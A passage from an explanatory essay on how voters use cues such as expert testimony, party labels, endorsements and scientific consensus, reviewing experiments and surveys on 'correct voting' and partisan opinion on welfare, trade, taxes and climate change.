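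Students who heard both experts did better than students who worked alone, and the gain came from the problems on which both experts told the truth. The listeners seem to have assumed that the two rivals must be right when they agreed. This rule is sound as long as the friendly expert never lies, because any answer both experts give must then be true. A voter can reason in much the same way when usual opponents take the same side on a measure, provided she is right that they are opponents.

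Students also improved when the experts could argue over several rounds, even though the experts always ended up contradicting each other. A student who hears a reason can test it against the problem. *When Does Expert Testimony Improve Jurors' Decisions?* reports that these exchanges closed the gap between strong and weak students, as penalties and checks did.

An expert who was paid for wrong answers might still tell the truth. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Do Liars Believe?* repeatedly found speakers more honest than theory predicts, perhaps because they dislike lying or care what happens to the listener. *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) suggests another reason. People recorded true and false video messages about news events, and most of those asked to persuade told the truth even when they were paid to lie, because they wrongly expected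 the truth to be more convincing. Amateurs may therefore be safer to listen to than the model implies, but a professional campaign that tests its messages could discover that lies work just as well.

### Knowing whose side a speaker is on

Joseph's main objection to *The Democratic Dilemma* was that its model covers only choices between two options. Some decisions have more, as when jurors in a Massachusetts lawsuit over contaminated drinking water had to decide when particular chemicals had reached two wells. The jurors said they could not determine many of the dates, and they answered one question with a random date. Joseph also objected that people who rely on endorsements have less to contribute to political discussions, which leaves others worse off too.

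Another limit is that listening takes effort. Boudreau and McCubbins cite an experiment in which 97% of people took advice when it was free, half when it had a small cost and only 4% when the cost was larger, a pattern consistent with Downs's theory.

The more serious difficulty is that the researchers in these experiments announced how the speaker earned his money, or at least the odds, while voters have to work it out for themselves. Boudreau's example is Tom Vilsack, the former Iowa governor who endorsed Hillary Clinton after dropping out of the 2008 presidential race. A voter could not tell whether Vilsack thought Clinton was best for people like her or was looking after his own career. If she guesses wrong, she is like the listener who was 90% sure of her opponent, but without a pay rule that would correct her mistake.

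People may also judge a speaker's interests by things that have little to do with those interests. Someone who likes a politician will tend to assume that he wants what she wants, and in the model that assumption has the same effect as a well-founded one, because only her perception determines whether he persuades her. Lupia recognized that a voter who doesn't already know enough to decide for herself will choose well only if her perceptions are correct. He proposed publicizing endorsements and making it easier to "follow the money". That would have helped a Californian who did not realize that insurers were behind Proposition 104, but it would do less for a voter who knows who is paying and not whether the payer's interests conflict with hers.

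## Tests of shortcuts in presidential and mock elections

In 1976 President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale in Texas without taking off the corn husk. Popkin thought Mexican-American voters could reasonably hold this against him, because a candidate who knows a group's culture is more likely to understand its problems. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels asked how anyone could know whether the cue was reliable. Ford was running against Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, so his mistake was a useful cue only if he cared less about these voters than Reagan did. Bartels did not know whether that was true, and he was sure that Popkin didn't either.

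Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the votes of less and better informed people, as Lupia did, instead of judging the cues.

### A simulated informed electorate

In *Uninformed Votes*, Bartels (1996) made this comparison for the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. After each election, interviewers for a national survey asked people how they had voted and rated how much each person seemed to know about politics. Bartels converted the five possible ratings, from very low to very high, into scores of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95.

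He then estimated how a person's vote depended on her background, including her age, race, sex, religion, income, education, occupation and region. He made one set of estimates for fully informed voters and another for completely uninformed ones, and placed everyone else between the two according to her score:

leaning toward a candidate = score × leaning of an informed person like her + (1 − score) × leaning of an uninformed person like her

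A standard statistical formula turns the leaning into a probability. To simulate a fully informed electorate, Bartels set everyone's score to 1 and left their backgrounds unchanged.

Suppose union members in northern cities would vote Republican 30% of the time if fully informed and 50% of the time if they knew nothing. Under the model, a union member with a score of 0.5 has about a 40% chance of voting Republican, ten points more than if she were fully informed. Ignorance might make a rural business owner less likely to vote Republican. Bartels allowed for both effects because a better understanding of the candidates should make some people more Republican and others more Democratic.

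On average, people's actual chances of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the fully informed figure. Bartels later described the actual votes as about halfway between informed votes and coin tosses. "Fully informed" is a modest standard, since a score of 1 is only slightly above the score for people whom interviewers rated very high.

### Why the errors did not cancel

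Many of these deviations canceled out across the electorate, but not all. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. The actual popular vote differed from the simulated one by three points on average, and the evidence of a difference was strong in the last four of the six elections.

More than 200 years earlier, the French theorist Condorcet had given a reason to expect better. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But this calculation doesn't apply when many people follow the same cue, because their votes are not independent.

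In a hypothetical election, the challenger would win by 52% to 48% if everyone were informed, but one voter in ten chooses the wrong candidate. If each side loses 10% of its natural supporters this way, the challenger still wins with 51.6%. If the challenger loses 12% and the incumbent loses 8%, the challenger gets 49.6% and is defeated, although the total number of mistakes has hardly changed.

Judging a president by the economy is a common shortcut that requires no knowledge of policy, but it can produce lopsided errors like these. Bartels reports that voters mostly consider the economy in the election year and ignore the rest of the term. In the six decades before 2008, incomes grew more under Democratic presidents overall, but more under Republicans in election years. He estimates that this was enough to decide the elections of 1952, 1968 and 2000.

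### Campaigns on a scrolling screen

Bartels could not observe whether the people in his surveys had used shortcuts. To watch voters use them, the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran mock presidential campaigns with invented candidates. The 657 adults in their four experiments voted in a party primary and then in a general election.

Headings, such as a candidate's stand on defense spending, scrolled down a computer screen, six at a time. Clicking a heading opened the details, but the list kept moving, so anyone who stopped to read one item missed others. Occasionally a 20-second commercial took over the screen. A typical mock primary lasted 22 minutes and a general election 12.

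Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, called a vote correct if it met the informed-vote standard and measured this in two ways. The first let voters judge for themselves. After the primary, voters read briefing books on the candidate they had chosen and one rival, and the researchers encouraged them to switch if they had changed their minds. According to Rutgers' *Richard Lau*, about 70% kept their original choice. In primaries with four candidates, the computer picked a rival with views close to those of the voter's choice, which made the test harder but also made a wrong choice matter less. But some voters may have kept their choice because they didn't want to admit a mistake.

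For the second measure, the researchers calculated which candidate best matched each voter's preferences. Before the campaign, each voter answered questions about her opinions, her party and the groups she liked. If she looked up the same topic for at least two candidates, the researchers assumed that it mattered to her. They scored every candidate on each of these topics, from −1 for the least favorable to her to +1 for the most, and averaged the scores. A vote was correct if it went to the candidate with the highest average. For example, if she looked up crime policy and endorsements for two candidates, one who scored 0.8 and −0.2 would average 0.3, and one who scored 0.3 and 0.5 would average 0.4, so a vote for the second would be correct.

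Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk report in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* that the two measures agreed about 74% of the time. They adapted the second measure to survey data and estimated that 75% of voters chose correctly in the nine presidential elections from 1972 to 2004. The figure ranged from just under 51% in 1980, when a prominent third candidate ran, to just over 85% in 2004.

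### Who benefits from shortcuts

In *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, Lau and Redlawsk (2001) tracked five shortcuts in the mock campaigns: a candidate's party, ideology, endorsements, poll standing and appearance. They inferred that a voter relied on a shortcut if she opened the relevant items early and often. Nearly everyone used each shortcut at least a little. Items related to the five shortcuts made up 43% of everything people opened, but random clicking would have produced a similar figure.

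In the primaries, heavy use of the first three shortcuts raised the chance of a correct vote by 20% among politically sophisticated people and lowered it by almost 21% among unsophisticated ones. Lau and Redlawsk explain that an expert learns much more than a novice from words like "Republican" and "liberal". Sophisticated voters who relied little on shortcuts did hardly better than novices. The pattern was similar in the general elections.

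Using surveys from 1988 to 2004, Lau and colleagues estimated that going from the lowest to the highest level of political knowledge raised a strong partisan's chance of voting correctly from 27% to 62%, but made almost no difference for people without a party loyalty. If shortcuts could replace knowledge, knowledge should have mattered less for strong partisans, who had a party cue to follow.

The evidence that shortcuts harmed novices is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. People decided how much to use shortcuts, so the novices who relied on them most may also have been the least interested in the task. Party labels were also useless for choosing between primary candidates from the same party, and novices who kept opening them had less time for anything else. That problem can't explain the general election results, where the candidates belonged to different parties.

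In another experiment, the researchers varied how typical the other party's candidate was. The typical candidate was a moderate, while the atypical one was very liberal on some issues and very conservative on others, with positions that averaged out to about the same place. When the candidate was typical, 81% of the sophisticated voters who relied heavily on party voted correctly, compared with about 55% of those who did not. When the candidate was atypical, 58% of those who relied heavily on party voted correctly, compared with 77% of those who did not. Sophisticated voters had learned what each party's politicians usually think, and this misled them about a candidate who didn't fit the pattern. The same could happen with superintelligence if politicians' views on it do not follow the usual party lines.

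### Clearer information and more effort

Even an expert needs useful cues. Kuklinski and Quirk argued in *Reconsidering the Rational Public* (2000) that American politics gives voters much less help than defenders of shortcuts assume. In the health care debate of the 1990s, for example, President Clinton promised that his plan would satisfy six principles, including choice, savings and quality. His opponents rarely admitted that their own plans would leave some people without coverage for the foreseeable future. Voters who followed their party's cue learned which plan to support but not what they would have to give up for it.

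Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2001) tested whether people would make better judgments with more help. In January 1996 they surveyed 1,160 adults in Illinois about seven goals for health care reform, such as covering everyone, avoiding job losses and not raising taxes or premiums. No plan could fully achieve all seven. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how completely a plan had to meet each goal before they would accept it. Without help, their ratings averaged 7.4, and the most common answer on six of the seven goals was 10.

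*When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* (Somin, 2004) describes the same habit in attitudes to government as a whole. Most Americans with an opinion thought the federal government was too large but also wanted it to spend more in almost every major area.

The researchers reminded some respondents that government programs almost always require giving up one thing to get another, and asked some to imagine being a responsible public official. Neither step had a detectable effect alone, but together they lowered the average demand by about 0.8 points. A milder request to take time and think had no detectable effect, even with the reminder. People apparently needed both a reason to make an effort and some idea of what to look for.

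In the last experiment, the researchers described two conflicts explicitly. For example, they told people that experts say the country cannot both cover everyone and keep taxes down. Respondents could choose either goal, accept some of both, or reject the experts' view and insist on having both. In both conflicts, 57% accepted a compromise or gave up a goal, and only 16% refused to do so either time. Education and political knowledge, which had made a difference in all the earlier versions, no longer had a detectable effect.

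This is the most encouraging result in these studies for people who know little about politics. After experts supplied the factual constraint, respondents tended to choose according to their values, with liberals favoring coverage and conservatives favoring lower taxes. But the researchers had also made the question much easier, so the results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Some people may have deferred to the word "experts" and might have accepted a false constraint just as readily. Kuklinski and colleagues designed the statements to be at least as clear as anything voters hear in real politics, and they did not expect politicians or the media to provide such help.

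### How bad are these results?

Tossing a coin would give 50% correct votes in a two-candidate race, so 75% is only halfway from guessing to perfection. Still, defenders of shortcuts can point out that 70% or 75% is a good score for people who pay so little attention to politics, and it pleasantly surprised Lau and Redlawsk. Whether it is good enough depends mostly on how evenly the errors are split between the candidates. Lau and colleagues estimate that the split was uneven, and that Democratic candidates would have received about six points more of the national vote on average between 1980 and 2004 if everyone had voted correctly.

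Bartels found the opposite tilt, with ignorance slightly helping Democrats. The two analyses cover different elections and define an informed vote differently. Lau and colleagues take a voter's party loyalty and opinions as given and ask which candidate fits them best, while Bartels allows that knowing more could change the loyalty and opinions themselves. Both analyses suggest that voters' mistakes can change the result of a close election.

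A more serious objection is that well-informed people may vote differently for reasons other than information, such as their values or personalities, which a list of background characteristics won't capture. Sekhon points out in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies* that Bartels left party loyalty and ideology out of his model because information might have shaped them. Without them, the model predicted many votes badly. When Sekhon repeated the analysis with a method that gives less weight to badly predicted votes, the effect of information disappeared.

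Sekhon then used surveys that interviewed the same Americans more than once during a campaign. He matched people whose level of information had changed with people whose level had not. The matched people had started with the same party loyalty and previous vote, and had given similar answers to the other questions. In September the two groups differed in how they planned to vote. By election day he could no longer detect a difference, and he concluded that the campaign had given less informed voters the cues they needed.

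This is good evidence that Americans do not have to follow a presidential campaign closely to vote like similar people who do. It is weaker evidence against Bartels, because people learn much less in a few months than in decades of following politics. If that longer experience influenced which party they joined, matching people by party hides part of its effect.

Sekhon does not claim either group votes well, and informed voters do make mistakes. In 1988 most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Bartels notes that such errors are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general.

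Sekhon's method gave a different result for Mexico's 2000 election, where information still affected votes on election day. He suggests that poorly informed voters do better in older democracies because established parties, interest groups and news media give them cues. A vote on superintelligence may therefore resemble Mexico's election more than a US presidential race, because neither American party has much of a track record on the issue.

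## Experiments that put party labels on policies

In a party-cue experiment, everyone reads about the same policy, and researchers randomly vary which party appears to support it. This lets them control which voters receive a cue, which they could not do in the elections described so far.

### Cohen's welfare plans

For *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen recruited liberal and conservative college students with strong views on welfare. Each student read what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed state program. One version offered a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The other offered $250 a month for at most 18 months, with few other benefits. Almost every real program at the time fell between the two.

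The report also stated either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse, and quoted a politician from each side. The table shows how 72 students rated the plans, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous plan, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
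| Strict plan, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous plan, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Strict plan, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh plan from Democrats to a lavish one from Republicans, while conservatives preferred the lavish plan from Republicans to the harsh one from Democrats. On average, liberals rated a plan 2.3 points higher when their own party supported it than when the other party did, and conservatives rated it 2.8 points higher.

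The students still noticed what was in the plans. Both groups rated a Republican plan higher if it was generous, and there was weaker evidence that they preferred a Democratic plan if it was strict. Cohen had not predicted this. One explanation he offers is that people trust a source that goes against its usual bias, for the same reason they believe someone who admits something against their own interest.

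In a second study, 54 liberal students read about one of the plans with or without party labels. Without labels, they preferred the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31. When Democrats backed the strict plan and Republicans the generous one, students preferred the strict plan by 5.00 to 3.20. Cohen concluded that students who saw the labels gave the content no weight.

Such a strong conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers. The Democratic label raised the strict plan's rating by about 1.7 points, and the Republican label lowered the generous plan's by about 1.6. Together the labels moved the ratings by more than 3 points in favor of the strict plan, while the difference in content moved them only 1.4 points the other way. A student who added the effects of label and content would therefore also have preferred the strict plan. The study didn't test a generous Democratic plan or a strict Republican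 one, which could have settled this. The first study tested both, but with only about nine students for each number in the table.

Careless reading does not explain the results. In a third study, conservative students saw both plans side by side, and their preference reversed in the same way when each plan was labeled with the party less likely to support it. Students who saw labels reported reading just as closely as those who did not, and remembered about as many details.

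The students denied that their party had influenced them. In the first study, they rated the importance of several influences from 1 to 7, giving 5.7 to the details of the proposal, 5.9 to their own philosophy of government and 3.3 to what the typical Democrat or Republican believed. In the later studies, students who had seen labels did not rate their party's influence significantly higher than students who had seen none. But they thought other people were influenced more. In the fourth study, liberals rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.4 for themselves, 5.2 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.6 for the average Republican.

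That fourth study also showed how a label can change a person's mind. Forty-nine liberal students read about a job training program and wrote an editorial that they thought would go to a policy institute. Without party information, 76% wrote in favor. When the report added that Democrats opposed the program, 71% wrote against it. The two groups seem to have imagined different programs. Among those told of the Democrats' opposition, 54% described something strict, such as a scheme that pushed poor people into menial work, compared with 16% of the others.

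### What happens when people know more

The political scientist John Bullock reported more optimistic results from two experiments in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). People who received a fair amount of information about a policy gave that information at least as much weight as their party's position, and the party labels did not seem to stop them from thinking about the policy. But the labels still influenced them, as Ferrari points out in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* (2026).

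Part of the contrast with Cohen comes from how these experiments measure content against labels. The two have no common unit, so a researcher can make content look more important by choosing policies that are further apart, or make labels look more important by using stronger endorsements. Cohen recognized this and thought that liberals might well reject a Democratic plan to abolish all welfare aid. He defended his design by arguing that his two plans already differed more than real programs did, while the party information was typical of ordinary political news.

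Cohen's labels were fairly strong, though, because near-unanimous support came with a quotation that gave students a reason to agree. In a small follow-up with 29 liberals, he removed the quotations and told some of them only what share of each party supported the generous plan. Learning that Democrats opposed it lowered their rating by 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 in the second study. He had also chosen strong partisans and given the parties positions opposite to their usual ones, so the label conflicted with the content as much as possible.

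The amount of detail probably matters too. Students who read the job training report could imagine good jobs or bad ones, and a fuller description would have left less room for that. But detail was not always enough. Some students in that study read a version with scientific evidence that the program worked. They rated its arguments as equally strong whether or not Democrats opposed the program, yet the Democrats' opposition turned them against the program just as much.

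More recent work supports Bullock's emphasis on information. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear policy information made people less likely to base their opinions on party cues. Encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect, much as in Kuklinski and colleagues' health care surveys. Cohen's students were already reading carefully, so asking them to think harder might not have helped either.

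### Leaders who break with their party

Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same issues, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could truthfully attribute either position to him. They told some people that Trump supported a higher minimum wage, for example, told others that he opposed it, and told a comparison group nothing about his views. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they heard was his.

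The people most likely to follow Trump, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position, were those who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of him, and self-described conservatives. If "conservative" described a set of policy principles, the last group should have resisted his liberal positions. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty motivates opinion more than ideology does. But defenders of shortcuts would also expect people who know little about politics to follow Trump, since they have the most use for a cue.

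When people hear a leader take a position, they usually hear an argument for it too. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, separated the leader's influence from the argument's in an experiment with more than 13,000 Democrats and Republicans around the 2020 election. Some participants listened to a real excerpt in which Barack Obama or Trump spoke for or against immigrants, and some heard an actor read the same words without naming the president. Others heard a president's speech about pardoning a Thanksgiving turkey, to test whether the voice alone had an effect, and the rest heard nothing.

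The presidents' immigration speeches moved beliefs by about 2–8% in the direction of the message, and in nearly all cases the actor's version accounted for most of the change. The president's identity added to the effect only when his own supporters heard him depart from their party's line, as when Republicans heard Trump speak well of immigrants. In those cases, it accounted for 44–60% of the change. The turkey speeches had no detectable effect.

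This is good evidence that people respond to arguments, even emotional ones without facts, but weaker evidence that leaders add nothing when they say what everyone expects. The actor's listeners knew that the words came from a president, and many could probably guess that a hostile speech about immigrants was Trump's. Those who guessed correctly would have received the cue along with the message. Listeners would more often guess wrong when a president had departed from his party's line, and his voice made a difference in those cases.

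In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard studied two cases in which Danish parties suddenly changed position, one on unemployment benefits and one on early retirement. They had interviewed the same voters in five rounds around the time of the changes. The parties' supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted the opinions they had given earlier. This answers the complaint that party cues work only on students reading about invented policies. But the parties also explained their decisions in public, so some supporters may have responded to the reasons.

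Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether party loyalty keeps people from being persuaded by arguments. Their 2023 experiment covered 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, with 4,531 American partisans. Some participants read a message, some learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the position opposite to the message's, and some received both. The leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but the message was about as persuasive with the leader's opposition as without it. People seem to have treated the two as separate information and added them up. Cohen's second study can also be read this way.

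### Why one issue is not enough

Most of these experiments used only a few policies, and the choice of policy makes a large difference to the measured effect of party labels. In 2022 Tappin studied this difference by reanalyzing earlier data and running a new experiment on 34 American issues. He estimated that the variation between issues was one-third to two-thirds as large as all the variation between published studies. Two studies could therefore produce considerably different estimates of the power of party cues just because one used tax policies and the other used farm subsidies.

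Party labels change opinions little on familiar issues partly because people already know where the parties stand. Even the comparison group, which isn't shown the label, includes people who received the cue before the experiment. The effect of a label can also depend on the type of issue. In *Uncertain Signals*, Ma and Miles (2025) found that support for a trade agreement fell when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. Favorable cues had little effect. In a follow-up, the same unfavorable cues had no significant effect on opinions about tax and youth employment policies.

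An average across many issues poorly predicts the result for any single issue, so polls that put party labels on AI policies have to be judged on their own results.

### Delegation or loyalty

Researchers disagree about why people follow their party. Some see it as delegation, in which a voter has learned that her party usually wants what she wants and knows more than she does about most policies. Following it saves her time and usually gives her the answer she would have reached herself. This fits Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for learning from a speaker. Others see it as loyalty, in which a voter follows her party because it is part of who she is and agreeing with it supports her side. She then uses motivated reasoning to find merit in whatever it proposes.

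Both readings predict that labels will change opinions, so evidence that they do cannot show which reading is right. The change in how Cohen's students described the job training program cannot show this either. A Democrat might picture menial jobs to justify opposing the program out of loyalty, or she might reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the jobs after hearing that her party opposes job training for the poor.

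Better evidence would come from changing something that matters on one reading but not on the other:

| What changes | If people are delegating | If people are loyal |
|---|---|---|
| They learn what the policy would do | The label should matter less | The label should keep its effect |
| They hear a good argument against their leader | They should take it into account | They should discount it |
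| They learn that the party had a selfish motive | They should follow it less | They should dismiss the report and keep following |
| They learn that the cue is unreliable | They should follow it less | They should carry on as before |

Bullock's and McKay's results on policy information support the delegation reading, as does the finding that arguments work despite a leader's opposition. The students who rejected job training even though they accepted that the case for it was strong fit the loyalty reading better. So does a result from another 2021 article by Slothuus and Bisgaard, in which people kept following party cues on policies that affected their own finances. People who rely on a party because policies are hard to judge should need it less when they can see what they would gain or lose.

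Feelings about the other party matter too. In an early draft titled *Affect or Ideology?*, Fuller, de la Cerda and Rametta (2023) showed about 3,100 American adults bills on the minimum wage, border protection and farm subsidies, and varied who had proposed them. People reacted more negatively to the other party's bills if they liked their own party much more than the other, but their ideology did not have this effect. Although this looks like loyalty, a voter may dislike a party because it has often supported things she opposes, and her dislike is then a rough summary of its record.

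Ferrari cites work by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues in which people thought harder when their party took an unusual position, but still followed it. Shortcuts are supposed to save effort, so this suggests that people were working to justify the party's choice. They may also have been checking whether they could still trust the party. Ma and Miles found that unfavorable cues made people more likely to look for further information about trade agreements, which suggests that they hadn't made up their minds from the label alone.

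Most people probably do some of both. We can't tell from either reading whether they choose well, because a voter who delegates can trust a party that has stopped representing her, and a loyal voter can belong to a party that happens to be right. If we take the liberal students' choice without labels as the informed one, then the labels in Cohen's second study led them to the wrong plan by the informed-vote standard. But Cohen assigned the parties positions they would rarely take, so his studies cannot show how often labels mislead people in ordinary politics.

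### When lobbyists are behind the party's position

*Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison, 2021) provides the clearest test of whether a party's motives matter. In three experiments, American partisans read about a policy with no party positions, with their own party in favor, or with their own party in favor after lobbying or donations from groups that stood to benefit. The article that mentioned donations quoted an analyst who called them "a huge down payment".

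| Experiment | Partisans | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 1,013 | Moving air traffic control to a private nonprofit |
| February 2019 | 1,582 | Raising either sales or income tax and cutting the other |
| March–April 2019 | 2,460 | The same tax changes |

Across the three, the party's endorsement raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. News of the lobbying reduced that effect by roughly half.

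People who rely on their party as a shortcut might still follow it if the lobbyists were on their side, so in the third experiment Robison varied whether the money came from companies, labor unions or unnamed interest groups. Donations from unions reduced the effect of the party's endorsement among Democrats by 5 points, although Democrats like unions more than Republicans do. Among Republicans, donations from companies reduced it by 12 points, more than donations from unions did. People also became more reluctant to follow the party when its position matched its reputation. People who read about the donations still expected almost as much good from the tax change as those who read only the endorsement.

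Robison explains the results by describing people as "wary cooperators", who are willing to go along with their group but hate being used by self-serving leaders, and will give up something they want rather than be used. This explanation fits the results better than blind loyalty does. It is harder to distinguish from delegation, because news of the donations also made the policy seem further from people's own ideology, and a union's sponsorship does not necessarily reassure Democrats. In a 2012 survey, Democrats rated their warmth toward unions at an average of only 66 on a 100-point scale.

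A fourth experiment, in September 2020, used the same tax policies with 1,027 people. The endorsement raised support by 12 points on its own and by 10 points with news of the donations, a difference that could easily be chance. Robison suggests that people may have been more eager to defend their party during a presidential campaign. If so, news about donations has the least effect when people are about to vote, though other explanations are possible. When all four experiments are combined, news of the donations still cuts the endorsement's effect from about 8 points to 4.

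The same reaction could affect opinion on AI, where companies and investors have spent heavily on campaigns. It is less clear whether it would help voters, because a donation may have bought the party's position or gone to politicians who already held it. As Robison acknowledges, someone who rejects the policy in both cases will reject some good policies as well as some bad ones. In the first two experiments, some people instead read that their party had consulted experts and the public, which generally made them more willing to follow it. A party could exploit this by announcing consultations that had little influence on its decision.

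### Warning people about their own party

Ferrari tested a general warning instead of news about a particular decision. In a survey experiment, 798 American partisans gave their opinions on eight policies. Four were familiar, such as gun checks and taxes on the rich, and four were obscure, such as a larger budget for oceanography. For each policy, participants saw either no party positions or one party in favor and the other against. Some participants first read that both parties in Congress sometimes support policies that many of their own voters would reject if they thought carefully.

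When Republicans in Congress supported a policy and Democrats opposed it, Republican participants' support rose by 30 points, and the warning removed about 14 of them. Democrats' support fell by 20 points, and the warning restored about 6, though that could be chance. The Republican numbers may overstate the effects because the analysis uses Democrats as its baseline. If the model is a standard one of that kind, the Republican figures are differences from the Democratic ones, and the label raised Republican support by about 10 points, of which the warning removed about 8.

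When the parties switched sides, the warning had no detectable effect on anyone. Democrats already supported most of the policies, so their party's endorsement could not raise support much, and the warning had little to undo. This does not explain the result for Republicans. The warning mentioned only policies that a party supports, so perhaps Republicans did not apply it to policies their party opposed.

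The warning did make people less confident in judging a policy's contents by the party endorsing it. But it didn't help them distinguish misleading endorsements from reliable ones. A voter who becomes equally suspicious of both will make fewer mistakes only if her party often misleads her, or if she then finds out what the policy would do.

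## Following scientists on climate change and Covid-19 vaccines

A voter who has reason to doubt her party can look instead to people who study the subject. That should work best on a factual question that nearly all of them answer the same way, such as the cause of climate change. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, put the agreement in peer-reviewed research that human activity is changing the climate at 97% to 99.9%. Yet whether an American accepts this depends heavily on her party, much more than it used to.

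Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* compares what respondents in 2001 and March 2026 said was causing temperatures to rise. The table shows the share who blamed pollution from human activities more than natural changes.

| | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% |

The gap between the parties grew from 20 points to 62, and Republicans moved further than Democrats. Now 6% of Republicans worry a great deal about global warming, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded for them.

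Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports a similar result from a differently worded question, which also let people answer that they were not sure or that there was no solid evidence of warming. Among Democrats, 75% said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, compared with 21% of Republicans. The gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since Pew began asking in 2016, so most of it probably existed by then.

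### Doubt after Democratic cues

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, give more weight to what Republicans heard from Democrats than to the familiar explanation that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spread doubt about the science. Their 2018 analysis of news coverage found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican ones and consistently treated warming as a serious problem. Republican messages were ambiguous until late in the period studied. In 2008 the Republican presidential nominee, John McCain, was still campaigning for mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. Republicans who followed the news in those years would have known Al Gore's position but might not have known their own party's.

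For the 2020 article, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They compared it with an automated count of party cues in the news. Skepticism moved with those cues, especially the Democratic ones, including among Republicans. Many Republicans apparently became more skeptical because of Democrats' certainty about climate change.

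Timing alone can't establish that the cues had an effect, because Democrats talked about the climate most when they were proposing laws, and Republicans may have been reacting to the prospect of higher energy prices. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, some of whom were shown party cues, and they read the results as further evidence of an effect.

Opposing whatever the other side supports can be a sensible way to judge a policy, as it was for the California drivers who voted against the insurers. But people can't judge what causes warming this way, because the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature does not depend on who supports taxing it. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how party cues turned climate change from a "hard" issue, one that takes technical understanding, into an "easy" one that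 people could answer from loyalty. Relying on loyalty did not make it easier to answer correctly.

### Zaller's model

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers a model of how this happens. A message changes someone's mind only if she receives it, meaning that she hears and understands it, and then accepts it:

chance that a message changes her mind = chance she receives it × chance she accepts it once received

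People who follow politics closely receive more messages. They are also better at noticing when a message comes from the other side, so they reject more of the ones that conflict with their politics. People who pay little attention often don't notice where those messages come from, but would reject them too if they did.

In a hypothetical group of people not yet convinced that warming is dangerous, a message saying that it is reaches 10% of the inattentive, 50% of the moderately attentive and 90% of the attentive. If leaders of both parties endorse the message, 80% of the people it reaches accept it, whatever their party. If Democratic leaders endorse it and Republican leaders dispute it, 80% of the Democrats it reaches still accept it. Among the Republicans it reaches, 50% of the inattentive accept it, but only 30% of the moderately attentive and 10% of the attentive do. The share of each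 group that changes its mind is the share the message reaches multiplied by the share of those people who accept it.

| Attention to politics | Leaders agree: both parties | Leaders divide: Democrats | Leaders divide: Republicans | Party gap when leaders divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| High | 72% | 72% | 9% | 63 points |

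When leaders agree, attentive people in both parties shift their views together and inattentive people shift less, but when leaders disagree, attentive Republicans and Democrats end up furthest apart. The Democrats' message is then most likely to persuade Republicans who follow the news enough to hear it but not enough to know that their party objects. The example leaves out the Republican leaders' own message, which would also turn some Republicans who had accepted the science against it.

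Education is a rough measure of attention, and the Pew figures fit the model fairly well. Among Democrats, 90% of those with a postgraduate degree say humans are the main cause of climate change, compared with 63% of those who never went beyond high school. Among Republicans, the figure is about one in five at every level of education, so the party gap is widest among the most educated.

Evolution is a useful comparison because scientists agree about it and many conservatives reject it. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives who follow political news simply distrusted scientists more, they should also have doubted evolution more. Politicians argue about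 climate change far more than about evolution, which is the kind of difference we would look for under Zaller's model.

### Knowing more and disagreeing more

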